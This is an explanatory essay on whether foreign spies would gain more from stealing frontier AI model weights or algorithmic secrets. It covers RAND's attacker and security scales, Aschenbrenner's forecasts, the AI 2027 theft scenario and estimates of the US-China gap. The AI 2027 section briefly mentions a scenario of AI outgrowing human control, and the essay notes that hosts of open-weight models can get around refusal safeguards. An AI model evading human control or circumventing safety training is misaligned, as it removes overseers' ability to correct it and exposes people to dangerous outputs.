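# Algorithmic secrets and model weights as targets of state espionage in the AI race

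## What a spy can take from an AI developer

Model weights and algorithmic secrets are the two main things a foreign intelligence service could steal from an advanced AI developer. The weights are a very large file of numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run it. The secrets are the company's unpublished knowledge of how to make such models. Most writing on the subject treats AI as a race between the United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China, where DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the main challengers. The writers broadly agree that a theft could reduce the United States' lead, but they disagree about which theft would reduce it most, and so about what the companies should protect first.

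### How a model is made and run

Developers build a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, from data, computing power and methods. They begin with an architecture, a design that fixes how many numbers the model will contain and how they combine to turn an input into an output. The numbers start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word (a "token") in an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The second stage, post-training, uses smaller and more carefully chosen tasks to teach the model to follow instructions, work through problems and use tools. The numbers stop changing when post-training ends, and these final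 numbers are the model's weights.

RAND (2024), a report from an American nonprofit research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models date from 2023. Since then, training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, has kept growing several-fold a year.

A thief who copies the file avoids that cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which an expert might be able to work out from the structure of the weights, and chips for inference (running a trained model to get answers or work from it). Inference is cheap per answer (RAND's 2024 estimate was under half a cent for a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words), but the total cost grows with every user and every hour of use. A state that wanted to use a stolen model across its economy would therefore still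 need a great many chips.

Several Chinese companies publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, and these show what someone can do with a model's weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI systems, evaluated one called GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the files from a public website, loaded them onto cloud servers with Nvidia chips, and reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two standard tests without contacting Z.ai's service. CAISI also notes that whoever hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Someone who stole a model's weights would be in much the same position, but without published instructions for running the model.

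### What counts as an algorithmic secret

RAND uses the term "algorithmic insights", which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) defines as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition covers both the idea and the working code that implements it. It excludes data, chips and model weights. It also excludes textbook knowledge, unless a company has built that knowledge into a private implementation.

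They sort these insights by the stage at which each one works:

- **Training.** These improve a model before or during pretraining. The transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017 and on which nearly every large language model still rests, is the obvious case.
- **Post-training.** These raise the abilities of an existing model at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer.
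- **Inference.** These make a finished model cheaper to run, or get better work out of it. Quantization, for instance, stores each weight in fewer bits. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in an 8-bit version, which takes half the memory of the 16-bit one.

All three examples are public, which is why RAND can cite them. A spy today would presumably want their unpublished successors, which outsiders cannot list. Any claim about what a particular company's secrets are worth therefore involves a good deal of guesswork.

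### How the two targets differ

The most visible difference between model weights and algorithmic secrets is size. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which RAND says helps defenders because it makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Secrets range from a single remark to a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, and their size is not a reliable guide to their value. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 study pointed out that something like the central idea of the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

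A developer can also keep weights in one place, on servers and off every laptop. Most of the staff who use a model only send it inputs and get outputs back, so they don't need to read the file. A training recipe, by contrast, exists in code, in internal documents and in its inventors' memories, and a spy needs only one of the three. More people also have to work with the recipe, from the researchers who improve it to the engineers who make it run efficiently. Some methods are even visible from outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as a concept that rivals could easily notice and reverse-engineer, while a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the product.

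It is harder to compare how long weights and algorithmic secrets stay valuable. Stolen weights are worth most on the day of the theft and lose value each time the owner or the thief's own laboratories build a better model. An algorithmic secret loses its value when a better method replaces it or somebody else discovers it independently, which takes weeks for some secrets and years for others.

For the argument over priorities, the most important difference between stolen weights and stolen methods is how soon the thief can use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that weights give "immediate, deployable capability" because the thief can run the model, adapt it to new tasks and profit from it without further research. A method doesn't give the thief a model to run, but the thief can apply it to many later models, on its own chips and in its own way. Their example is reinforcement learning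 from human feedback. A state that had stolen the technique before its inventors published it would have gained no new model from the theft, but every language model it later trained would have been more usable. For this reason, they call certain insights more valuable, in some respects, than any single model.

A stolen training method is worth little to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to use it, although such a thief could still sell it to somebody better equipped. Whether the method or the weights are worth more therefore depends on the thief. A government with a modest stock of chips and no serious AI laboratory would get a working model from stolen weights and almost nothing from a stolen training method. China could use either, because it has laboratories that already train models not far behind the American ones, so for China in particular it is an open question which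 would be worth more.

### Where the categories run together

The two targets overlap, because a model's weights give away part of the recipe. They reveal the architecture, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to them can also reveal some of the innovations that went into making the model. How much they reveal is unclear, because the file records the result of training and may not show a clever way of cleaning data or ordering the training tasks. The recipe is less help in obtaining the weights, since someone who has all of it must still gather the data and pay for the training run.

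A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, without obtaining the original's weights or the algorithmic secrets behind it. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and RAND's 2026 study lists distillation among the legitimate inference techniques. But a rival can also open accounts with an American company, put a very large number of questions to its model and train on the replies. RAND included distillation in its 2024 catalogue of ways to attack model weights, even though the rival never gets the weights themselves. The result is an imitation, usually a partial one, and the rival must already have a decent model to train. Distillation is an odd form of espionage because the target is a product on sale to the public, but anyone estimating what theft has contributed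 to Chinese AI has to decide whether to count it.

### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

Whether a company can keep its secrets depends on who is trying to steal them, so RAND's 2024 study set out scales for both attackers and defenses. Five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, describe how much effort an attacker puts into one operation. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe defenses that should each stop an attacker at the OC level of the same number. The 2026 study keeps these scales and sets separate security levels for weights and for secrets.

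| Level | Attacker (OC) | People and time | Budget for the operation | Defence of the same level (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person with some security skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | Likely to stop amateur attempts |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Likely to stop most such attempts |
| 3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; an insider has fewer resources but starts with access | Up to $1 million | Likely to stop syndicates or insiders |
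| 4 | Standard operation by a leading state's agency | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Likely to stop most such operations |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | "Could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations |

State espionage falls in the last two rows. According to RAND, the most capable states can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. An insider is a person with authorised access who passes on what they know or hold, willingly or under pressure. RAND puts insiders at level 3, but that can mislead, because a state may recruit an insider and combine their access with the resources in row 4 or 5.

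The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists for the 2024 version, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 for the extension to secrets. The experts agreed much more closely about weak attackers than about strong ones, such as states. A company can aim for different levels for its weights and its methods, for example SL4 for weights and SL2 for methods, if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights. The levels for secrets build on those for weights, so a company that wants to protect its methods must also secure the underlying models.

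### How large the American lead is

In this debate, a lead means the time a rival needs to reach the leader's present capability. Nobody can observe that yet, so estimators measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as the rival's best. The two figures match only while the pace of progress stays steady. The estimate is also hard to make because new models arrive weeks or months apart and rarely score exactly the same, as the commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Matching the rival's model to the next American model above it makes the gap look short, while matching it to the next one below makes the gap look long. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' results and measure the distance between them.

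The longest record of the gap between Chinese and American models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into an index of capability. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months.

Careful estimates for 2026 put Chinese models about four to eight months behind American ones. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine tests in five fields, including two private tests whose answers no developer could have trained on. Its July assessment found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a gap of six months. That assessment used item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On hacking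 tasks alone, GLM-5.2 matched an American model only four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, similarly found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking skill of closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI gives an average gap of four months since January 2026, but between open-weight and closed models. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is close to the gap between Chinese and American models, though it would miss any better model that a Chinese company keeps to itself.

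Press reports give both higher and lower figures for the gap. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. In April, Stanford University's AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March (Business Today, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of about 3 percent and a Tsinghua University dean's estimate of two to three months.

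The near-zero figures deserve less weight. A percentage gap does not convert into time, and its size depends heavily on the choice of tests. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, the scores were 42 and 78. A test can no longer show much of a gap when every good model scores above 90 percent, but harder tasks still can. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) set Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. On average, it reached step 17, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29.

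A reasonable estimate of the American lead over Chinese models in mid-2026 is about six months, give or take two. The estimates behind this figure compare models that outsiders can test, but a spy inside a company could take a model it has not yet released and gain the months before its release as well. The measured gap may also already reflect some theft. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides the abilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and returning researchers. If the second part is large, the gap would be wider without those channels.

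## The view that leaked methods are the first danger

The best-known case for guarding methods before weights comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI able to do the job of an AI researcher, could arrive by 2027. In the chapter on espionage, "Lock Down the Labs", he argued that American companies had to secure their weights against China by the time AGI arrived, but needed to protect their algorithmic secrets "starting yesterday".

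### From better methods to a bigger lead

Aschenbrenner first claims that better methods contribute about as much to AI progress as more computing power does. Researchers compare the two using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A company that learns to train the same model with a third of the calculations has, in effect, three times as many chips. Aschenbrenner estimates that training compute and efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. He also counts on further gains from what he calls "unhobbling". One of his examples, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which gets more use out of abilities the model already has.

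His figure for efficiency has held up reasonably well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold a year from open models, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed fourfold.

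Until a year or two before Aschenbrenner wrote, AI companies published most of what they knew. Anyone could read about the transformer, the "Chinchilla" rules for matching a model's size to its quantity of training data, or mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model works on each token. He thought this openness was why China had some good models. By 2024 the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances, and he considered university research "surprisingly irrelevant". He therefore expected the companies' methods to diverge, and American companies to get years ahead of Chinese ones if they could keep their secrets.

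Aschenbrenner combined these claims into his most quoted estimate, that American secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more compute to a rival. If methods improve by a factor of 3.2 a year, a two-year lead is worth ten times as much compute, and a four-year lead is worth a hundred. In early 2025 Amodei told Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, that no gap of more than two years was feasible, which would leave only the bottom of the range. At the same yearly rate, the present lead of about six months is worth less than twice as much compute, although Aschenbrenner could reply that leaks keep the lead that short.

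He also argued that more chips would soon stop being enough to produce better models. Models are pretrained on text from the internet, and he thought the companies would soon run out of it, a limit known as the "data wall". The companies were working on ways around it, chiefly synthetic data (text that models write themselves) and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. He compared this to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that first imitated human games of Go and then improved by playing itself. In his view, a country that had the chips but no equivalent method for language models would be unable to get past the data wall.

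The data wall also explains why Aschenbrenner wanted the secrets under the strictest protection years before the weights. Researchers had to invent the methods for a 2027 system in the years before it, but its weights would not exist until training ended. A security programme begun in 2027 could not take back methods that a spy had copied in 2025.

I find this the most persuasive part of his case, but it has an awkward side.

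A method that provides an advantage in 2027 has to stay secret until then, and rivals have all that time to discover it themselves. Protecting it early only helps if they would need years to find it without stealing it.

### Why stolen weights and chips came second

Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that weights were "a little bit less important right now". He thought that stealing GPT-4, then among the best models in the world, would do little for China without the methods used to build it. In his view, GPT-4 was not powerful enough to change the balance between states, and a thief without those methods would be left with an ageing model. Amodei gave Schneider a technical reason for the same view. He said that running a stolen model is fairly easy, but using it to develop the next one is "substantially more difficult" because its makers have fitted it to their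 own cluster of chips.

Aschenbrenner did not expect this ranking to last. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research. He thought securing weights against a state would take years, so he wanted that work to start immediately too.

He also ranked secrets above the US export controls that have limited China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. He supported the controls, but guessed that they made computing perhaps three times more expensive for Chinese laboratories. He estimated that methods improve by about the same factor each year. Stealing one year of American progress would therefore cancel out the controls, and several years of leaks would outweigh them many times over. But if the controls cap the number of chips China can get at any price, as their supporters intend, a factor of three understates their effect.

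### Whether China needs to steal the methods

In the 2024 interview, Patel objected that the argument seems to require secrets that are easy to steal but hard to discover. He asked why Chinese researchers couldn't work out the trick for getting past the data wall themselves if it is simple enough to write on a napkin. He also asked what a spy could copy down if the trick depends on the intuition of someone like Alec Radford, the researcher behind OpenAI's early GPT models.

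Aschenbrenner answered that a method has layers. The top layer is the basic approach, such as predicting the next token across the whole internet, which takes moments to explain and gives much of the benefit. The middle layer consists of many details that matter. The bottom layer is the engineering skill needed to keep an enormous training run going, which is closer to tacit knowledge, the kind people learn by doing. He expected China to manage the engineering without help, but said "I don't know" when Patel asked why it could do that and not work out the reinforcement learning.

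He then turned to the German atomic project of the Second World War. Physicists needed a material to slow neutrons, and the candidates were graphite and heavy water. In 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly in Heidelberg and concluded that it would not work. Enrico Fermi had better measurements in the United States, but Leo Szilard had persuaded him, against his instincts, not to publish them. The Germans continued with heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers a key reason why they failed.

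The story shows that one unpublished result can matter a great deal, but this one mattered because the Germans had made a mistake and had nothing to check it against. Several Chinese companies now train large models and publish their results, so a mistake by one is much less likely to mislead the rest.

Patel said that Stalin's security chief had forced Soviet scientists to copy the American bomb although they had a better design. He took this as a sign that rivals often reach the same invention at about the same time, and he doubted that secrecy would gain two years. Aschenbrenner replied that even six months or a year would make a huge difference once AI began to speed up AI research. In his essay, he made the stronger claim that China would never get past the data wall without the secrets.

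### The forecast of a leak within two years

Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that American companies would "leak key AGI breakthroughs" to China in the next "12-24 months", a period that ended in June 2026.

The closest thing to the breakthrough he described is the reasoning model, which developers train largely by reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first prominent one in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek had the method by January 2025, seven months after the forecast, when it released its own reasoning model, R1, with the weights and an account of how it had trained them.

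No public evidence shows that DeepSeek got the method from a spy. The idea was visible in OpenAI's product, and DeepSeek had able researchers. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distillation, which is different from espionage. In March 2025, Amodei called DeepSeek the first Chinese company able to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as the American leaders. The forecast was right that China would soon have the breakthrough, but its author had also said that China would be stuck unless it stole the method, and R1 is strong evidence against that.

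Reviews of Aschenbrenner's predictions are similarly split. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) upheld his warnings about espionage but found that he had missed China's capacity to innovate independently. Harris left most of the analysis to Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude's example of confirmed spying was the case of Linwei Ding, who was convicted in January 2026 of stealing secrets from Google. Ding took the files in 2022 and 2023, before Aschenbrenner made his forecast, so the case cannot confirm it.

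In June 2026, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged that Leopold Aschenbrenner had been wrong to expect open models to fade and proprietary methods to give the United States a durable advantage. The scorecard, whose compiler used Claude for much of the research, put DeepSeek and Alibaba three to six months behind the best American models and credited DeepSeek with real advances in architecture. One reader objected that open models were still far enough behind for the advantage to be real. The compiler accepted that this was arguable, but answered that locking down the laboratories "buys time, not denial" if a nearly equal model is free to download months later.

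The size of the American lead over China doesn't show whether secrets leaked. In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025. Leaks would explain why American methods did not pull years ahead after the companies stopped publishing, but so would Chinese researchers finding the methods themselves or making up the difference by distillation.

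The lack of known thefts also does not prove much yet. A commenter on Harris's review pointed out that evidence of espionage might not have surfaced by now. The Ding case supports this, since the arrest became public only in 2024. A theft from 2025 could easily stay hidden until 2027 or later. China may also not have been trying as hard as Aschenbrenner expected. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission in April that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited "until recently". In his view, Chinese companies compete mainly to spread cheap and adequate models, while American companies compete to build the most capable ones. He thought the motives were growing, partly because Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do.

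### Amodei and the few lines of code

Amodei is the most senior person to have voiced the same fear. In March 2025 he said at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, that one thing he wanted from the new administration was help against industrial espionage. In CFR's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he says that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them, and added that "they may be succeeding".

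Amodei did not rank methods first, though people often cite the remark in support of Aschenbrenner's view. In the same answer he called export controls the most important policy for American national security, in any field. He also said that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year while spending on models rose about tenfold, so in his account money and chips were contributing more than methods.

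A secret can be worth a lot of money and still do little for a rival's position. If a few lines of code make a billion-dollar training run 10 percent cheaper, they save $100 million, but at Amodei's rate of fourfold improvement a year, that equals about four weeks of ordinary progress. As training budgets grow, the dollar value of such a secret rises, but the number of weeks stays the same. To close a six-month gap, a thief would need many secrets of this size or a much larger one, like the transformer.

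His later statements put more emphasis on chips. In early 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held a hypothesis he had first written down in 2017, that clever techniques don't matter very much compared with computing power, data and a few other basics. In May 2026 Anthropic called compute "the most important ingredient" for developing the best models.

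Few others have taken up the full ranking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues come closest. They argue that some insights are in certain respects worth more than any single model, but they don't tell companies which to protect first. Lohn lists weights, training know-how and chips as things China may want, but doesn't rank them. Mahmood's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, lists distillation first among Chinese methods and direct theft after it. In September, The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) aimed its case about theft mainly at Chinese open-weight models. Much of the American argument about stolen AI has shifted to distillation, which doesn't require a spy inside the company.

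In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published around 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Sheridan (2026), in *Why Anthropic's Massive Code Leak Is Now a National Security Concern*, describes a letter in which Representative Josh Gottheimer warned Amodei of the danger to national security. The code ran a tool built around the model and did not contain the method for training one, so the accident is a poor example of the leak that Aschenbrenner predicted.

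### Whether a company can keep a method secret

If methods always leak, there is little point in making their protection the first priority. Aschenbrenner's own account of the AI companies in 2024 makes it sound likely that they do. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. He also wrote that staff talked at parties in San Francisco and that a passer-by could learn things by looking through the office windows. He had heard that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

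Aschenbrenner answers with the example of quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which make money from mathematical models of the markets. Several people in the business had told him that they could give away most of their firm's "alpha", its edge over the market, in an hour's conversation with a competitor. Yet these firms often keep their edge for years or decades. He thinks an AI company could do the same. Many employees may need to know the general idea of a breakthrough, but he estimates that "only dozens" need the details that make it work, and a company can vet those people, separate them from one another and watch them closely.

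Anthropic had already tried something like this. Amodei told Patel in August 2023 that the company had begun to restrict knowledge of each of its "compute multipliers", designs that make training more efficient, to the staff who needed it, so that very few people could leak all of them, though more could leak one. He said that if everyone in a company of a thousand knew everything, there would certainly be a leaker and a spy. RAND likewise considers methods harder to protect than weights, but calls the problem "not intractable".

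The trading comparison is weakest on the most important point here, the identity of the thief. Jane Street has to protect its secrets from other firms and perhaps the occasional criminal. It is not known to have withstood a top-priority operation by a major intelligence service. Aschenbrenner more or less concedes this. He thinks good private security would stop ordinary economic espionage, but only a government could help a company withstand China's full effort.

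Trading firms also have advantages that AI companies lack. They don't sell access to their models, so outsiders can't study a new idea by using the product. Many also make departing staff wait months before joining a competitor. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, won't enforce most contracts of that kind, so a researcher there can join a rival immediately, still knowing trade secrets that they are bound not to disclose.

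The figure of "dozens" is Aschenbrenner's guess, and it covers only the details. He says many more people know the general idea, which is quick to pass on and gives much of the benefit. Written records may also be a growing risk. Lohn warns that as organisations restructure their work for AI agents, they write down know-how that used to exist only in the heads of experienced staff. If an AI company does the same with its training methods, a hacker who reaches those files can take the details without recruiting anyone who knows them.

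## The view that stolen weights matter most once models do research

One view is that stolen weights matter most once a model can help build its successor, because whoever copies them gets both a product and a tool for developing the next one. Aschenbrenner ranked methods above weights in 2024 because a thief could do little with the weights of that time. He expected the ranking to change once models could do this research, so the disagreement is largely about when that will happen.

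### What a thief gains from an automated researcher

A thief can run as many copies of a stolen model as it has the chips for. If the model can do AI research, each copy can propose a change to the training method, write the code, run a small experiment and use the result to decide what to try next. Forecasters measure the benefit with a research multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. A laboratory with a multiplier of 1.5 does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half.

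Stolen weights normally lose value as better models appear. A stolen model that can do AI research also goes out of date, but by then it has helped the thief build a successor, which can help build the next one.

The thief can also use the stolen model to find methods that its spies failed to steal. In a forum discussion of model theft, one contributor expected a model that could automate most AI research to quickly find methods that bring big savings, through cheaper training, much smaller models with the same abilities, and faster running of existing models. A thief that has only the methods is worse placed, because it must still pay for a training run before it has any model to do research.

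The view rests mainly on the claim that a stolen model could rediscover a company's algorithmic secrets. This is a good argument, but rediscovery takes work. Copies of a model might generate a thousand ideas for changes in an afternoon, but finding out which ones work takes experiments, and some methods show their benefit only in training runs on thousands of chips. The company that lost the weights has already run many of those experiments, including the ones that failed. Its records would save the thief much of that work, so a state that has the weights still has good reason to want the secrets.

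Aschenbrenner's worst case was that China would steal an automated researcher "on the cusp of an intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He thought China could put the stolen model to work immediately, even if it had been far behind, and that any American lead would vanish. Both countries would then race through the explosion with no time for safety. He compared the theft of weights to the Nazis getting a duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison understates his argument, because a stolen automated researcher, unlike a bomb, could help design its successor.

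His claim that the whole lead would vanish is harder to accept. The two sides would have the same model on the day of the theft, but the leader would have more chips to run it on. Another contributor to the forum discussion gave the example of a leader with a model that can automate 90 percent of AI research, and enough chips to train a much better model in four months and a roughly superintelligent one in another four. A rival with a fifth of the computing power steals the first model, but needs twenty months for each step. On these central estimates, the rival takes forty months to finish what the leader does in eight.

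The leader doesn't know that, however, and can only guess at the rival's speed. The contributor supposed that its guesses would run from 5 months to 80. Without the theft, the rival would have needed at least another year to build a comparable model, so the leader could have counted on 17 months instead of 5. It could have spent more than half of its computing power on safety and used the extra year to negotiate. The numbers are invented, and the contributor conceded that theft matters less if the last steps need a great deal of computing power. Still, the harm in this example, that the leader may well win but is afraid to slow down, is more believable than the one Aschenbrenner describes.

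Harjas (2026), in the blog post *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, rests the whole case on this harm. Harjas argues that the theft of an automated researcher would leave American companies with no lead to use for safety work, and that the United States should not let them push ahead until they can keep out a state's hackers. The post's opening evidence is a break-in last July, when a security startup took over two OpenAI employees' accounts and, according to the press report that Harjas cites, reached OpenAI's internal code. The break-in shows how exposed methods are, but it is weaker evidence about weights.

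### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of the theft of an AI that does research is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), a fictional month-by-month story of how AI might outgrow human control. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Eli Lifland a prize-winning forecaster. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and intended the story as a forecast. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to overtake human programmers, though their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that any one detail in such a story is unlikely. He gave the AI's goal as an example, at perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

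In the story, the leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years, keeping up with its algorithmic secrets and sometimes stealing code. AI 2027 describes stealing code as much easier than stealing weights and much harder to detect. In early 2025, the worst that can happen is still a leak of algorithmic secrets.

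In the scenario AI 2027, stolen weights become more valuable in early 2026, when OpenBrain's new model, Agent-1, speeds up the company's work on algorithms by 50 percent. If China stole the weights, it could do its own research nearly 50 percent faster. The speedup applies only to progress from better methods, which AI 2027 treats as about half of AI progress; the rest comes from growth in computing power. It accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, so achieving it takes more than making programmers write code 50 percent faster.

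In the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power by mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. DeepCent is also falling further behind on methods because its weaker models help less with research. This is a problem for the view that secrets matter most, since China has been reading OpenBrain's secrets for years and still can't keep up. It lacks both the chips and the model that now produces the new methods.

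China's leaders therefore decide to steal the weights, but they have to choose when. Their hackers think they can succeed, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. Taking Agent-1 now would use up their chance on a model that will soon be out of date, but if they wait for a better one, OpenBrain may improve its defences first.

A rough calculation shows why China might prefer to wait. If it steals Agent-1 in July 2026 and works 1.5 times as fast for the next twelve months, it completes 18 months of research, a gain of six. If it instead waits until February 2027 and steals Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's research, it does seven months at ordinary speed and five at triple speed. That makes 22 months of research, a gain of ten. On these numbers, waiting is better if the later theft has a more than 60 percent chance of success. The calculation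 leaves out the better Chinese models that Agent-1 might have helped to build in the meantime, which would favour stealing early.

In the story, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2's weights. OpenBrain detects the theft in progress, but too late to stop it. The President orders retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already gathered much of its computing power behind strong defences. DeepCent then hurries to get Agent-2 running efficiently. By March OpenBrain has Agent-3, which makes its algorithmic research four times as fast as it would be without AI. The theft gives China a powerful research assistant, but OpenBrain replaces that model within weeks.

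In the story, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but these do Russia little good because it has no serious AGI project. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2, which would have been more useful because it can hack almost as well as the best humans and Russia would not have to train it. The attempt fails because Russia started too late and had not placed its people well.

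### Whether a second theft would succeed

China's leaders face a dilemma over timing only because they expect a single chance to steal a model. If they could steal each new model as it appeared, they would have no reason to wait.

One reader on an internet forum called it naive to think that China could steal trade secrets freely but weights only once or twice, especially since it could also distill the models from their answers. One of the scenario's authors replied that a further theft, of Agent-3 or Agent-4, was "very plausible" and that whether to include one had been a toss-up. The authors settled on one theft for two main reasons. After the first, OpenBrain and the American government could make the next much slower and harder with few drawbacks. China would also be only two or three months behind through 2027, so another theft would gain it too little to justify the effort.

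That second reason is a significant concession from people who worry about stolen weights, because a rival that is already that close would gain little from a copy of the leader's newer model.

The first reason has since weakened. In the story, OpenBrain limits how fast data can leave its datacenters, so copying a very large file would take months. Another reply in the discussion was less optimistic about such limits, because developers had moved towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning and because a thief might be able to compress what it takes. Its writer guessed that China would steal the results of OpenBrain's later training again, and probably the full weights too. According to the same exchange, the story has only three main models between the first theft and December 2027, when OpenBrain's security becomes very good, so "once or twice" could mean two models out of three.

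A participant who had commented on the scenario before publication thought its security forecast had ignored one form of distillation, in which a rival copies the skills a model gained from reinforcement learning into its own model. The rival would still need the weights or an enormous training run if most of the model's abilities come from pretraining at enormous scale, but if most come from reinforcement learning, it may be able to get much of the benefit from the outputs alone.

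### Weights first and secrets soon after

In another forum discussion, about what companies should do once AI makes AI research ten times faster, one contributor proposed that a company first secure its weights well enough that a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing to get them within two years. "Quickly after that", the company would need the same level of security for its algorithmic secrets and against unauthorised use of its models on its own computers, for instance by a foreign state doing weapons research.

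Someone who had worked in computer security replied that no company would achieve this for a file in daily use. The measures would nearly shut the company down, the writer argued, so it would adopt weaker ones and call them equivalent. The writer leaned towards preparing for the consequences of a theft, but had little hope that companies would do that either.

Protecting the weights first makes sense because they produce the extra speed. But the argument for protecting secrets "soon after" may be stronger than its proponents acknowledge. A company whose research runs ten times faster also produces new methods ten times faster, so one month of its secrets is as valuable as ten months of them used to be. A spy who copied each new method would give the rival much of the benefit of the automated researcher without stealing its weights. The company could stop that leak by catching the spy, but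 it can't take back a copied model, which the thief can keep using.

The contributor also noted that "ten times faster" can mean either that AI research as a whole advances ten times faster or only that the labour going into it grows tenfold. In the second case progress might speed up much less, because experiments still have to wait for chips. The contributor wanted state-proof security in either case, but granted that in the second it might not be the most important thing.

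### How close the companies are to an automated researcher

How far the argument for weights applies today depends on how much research models can already do. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. In November OpenAI reported that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

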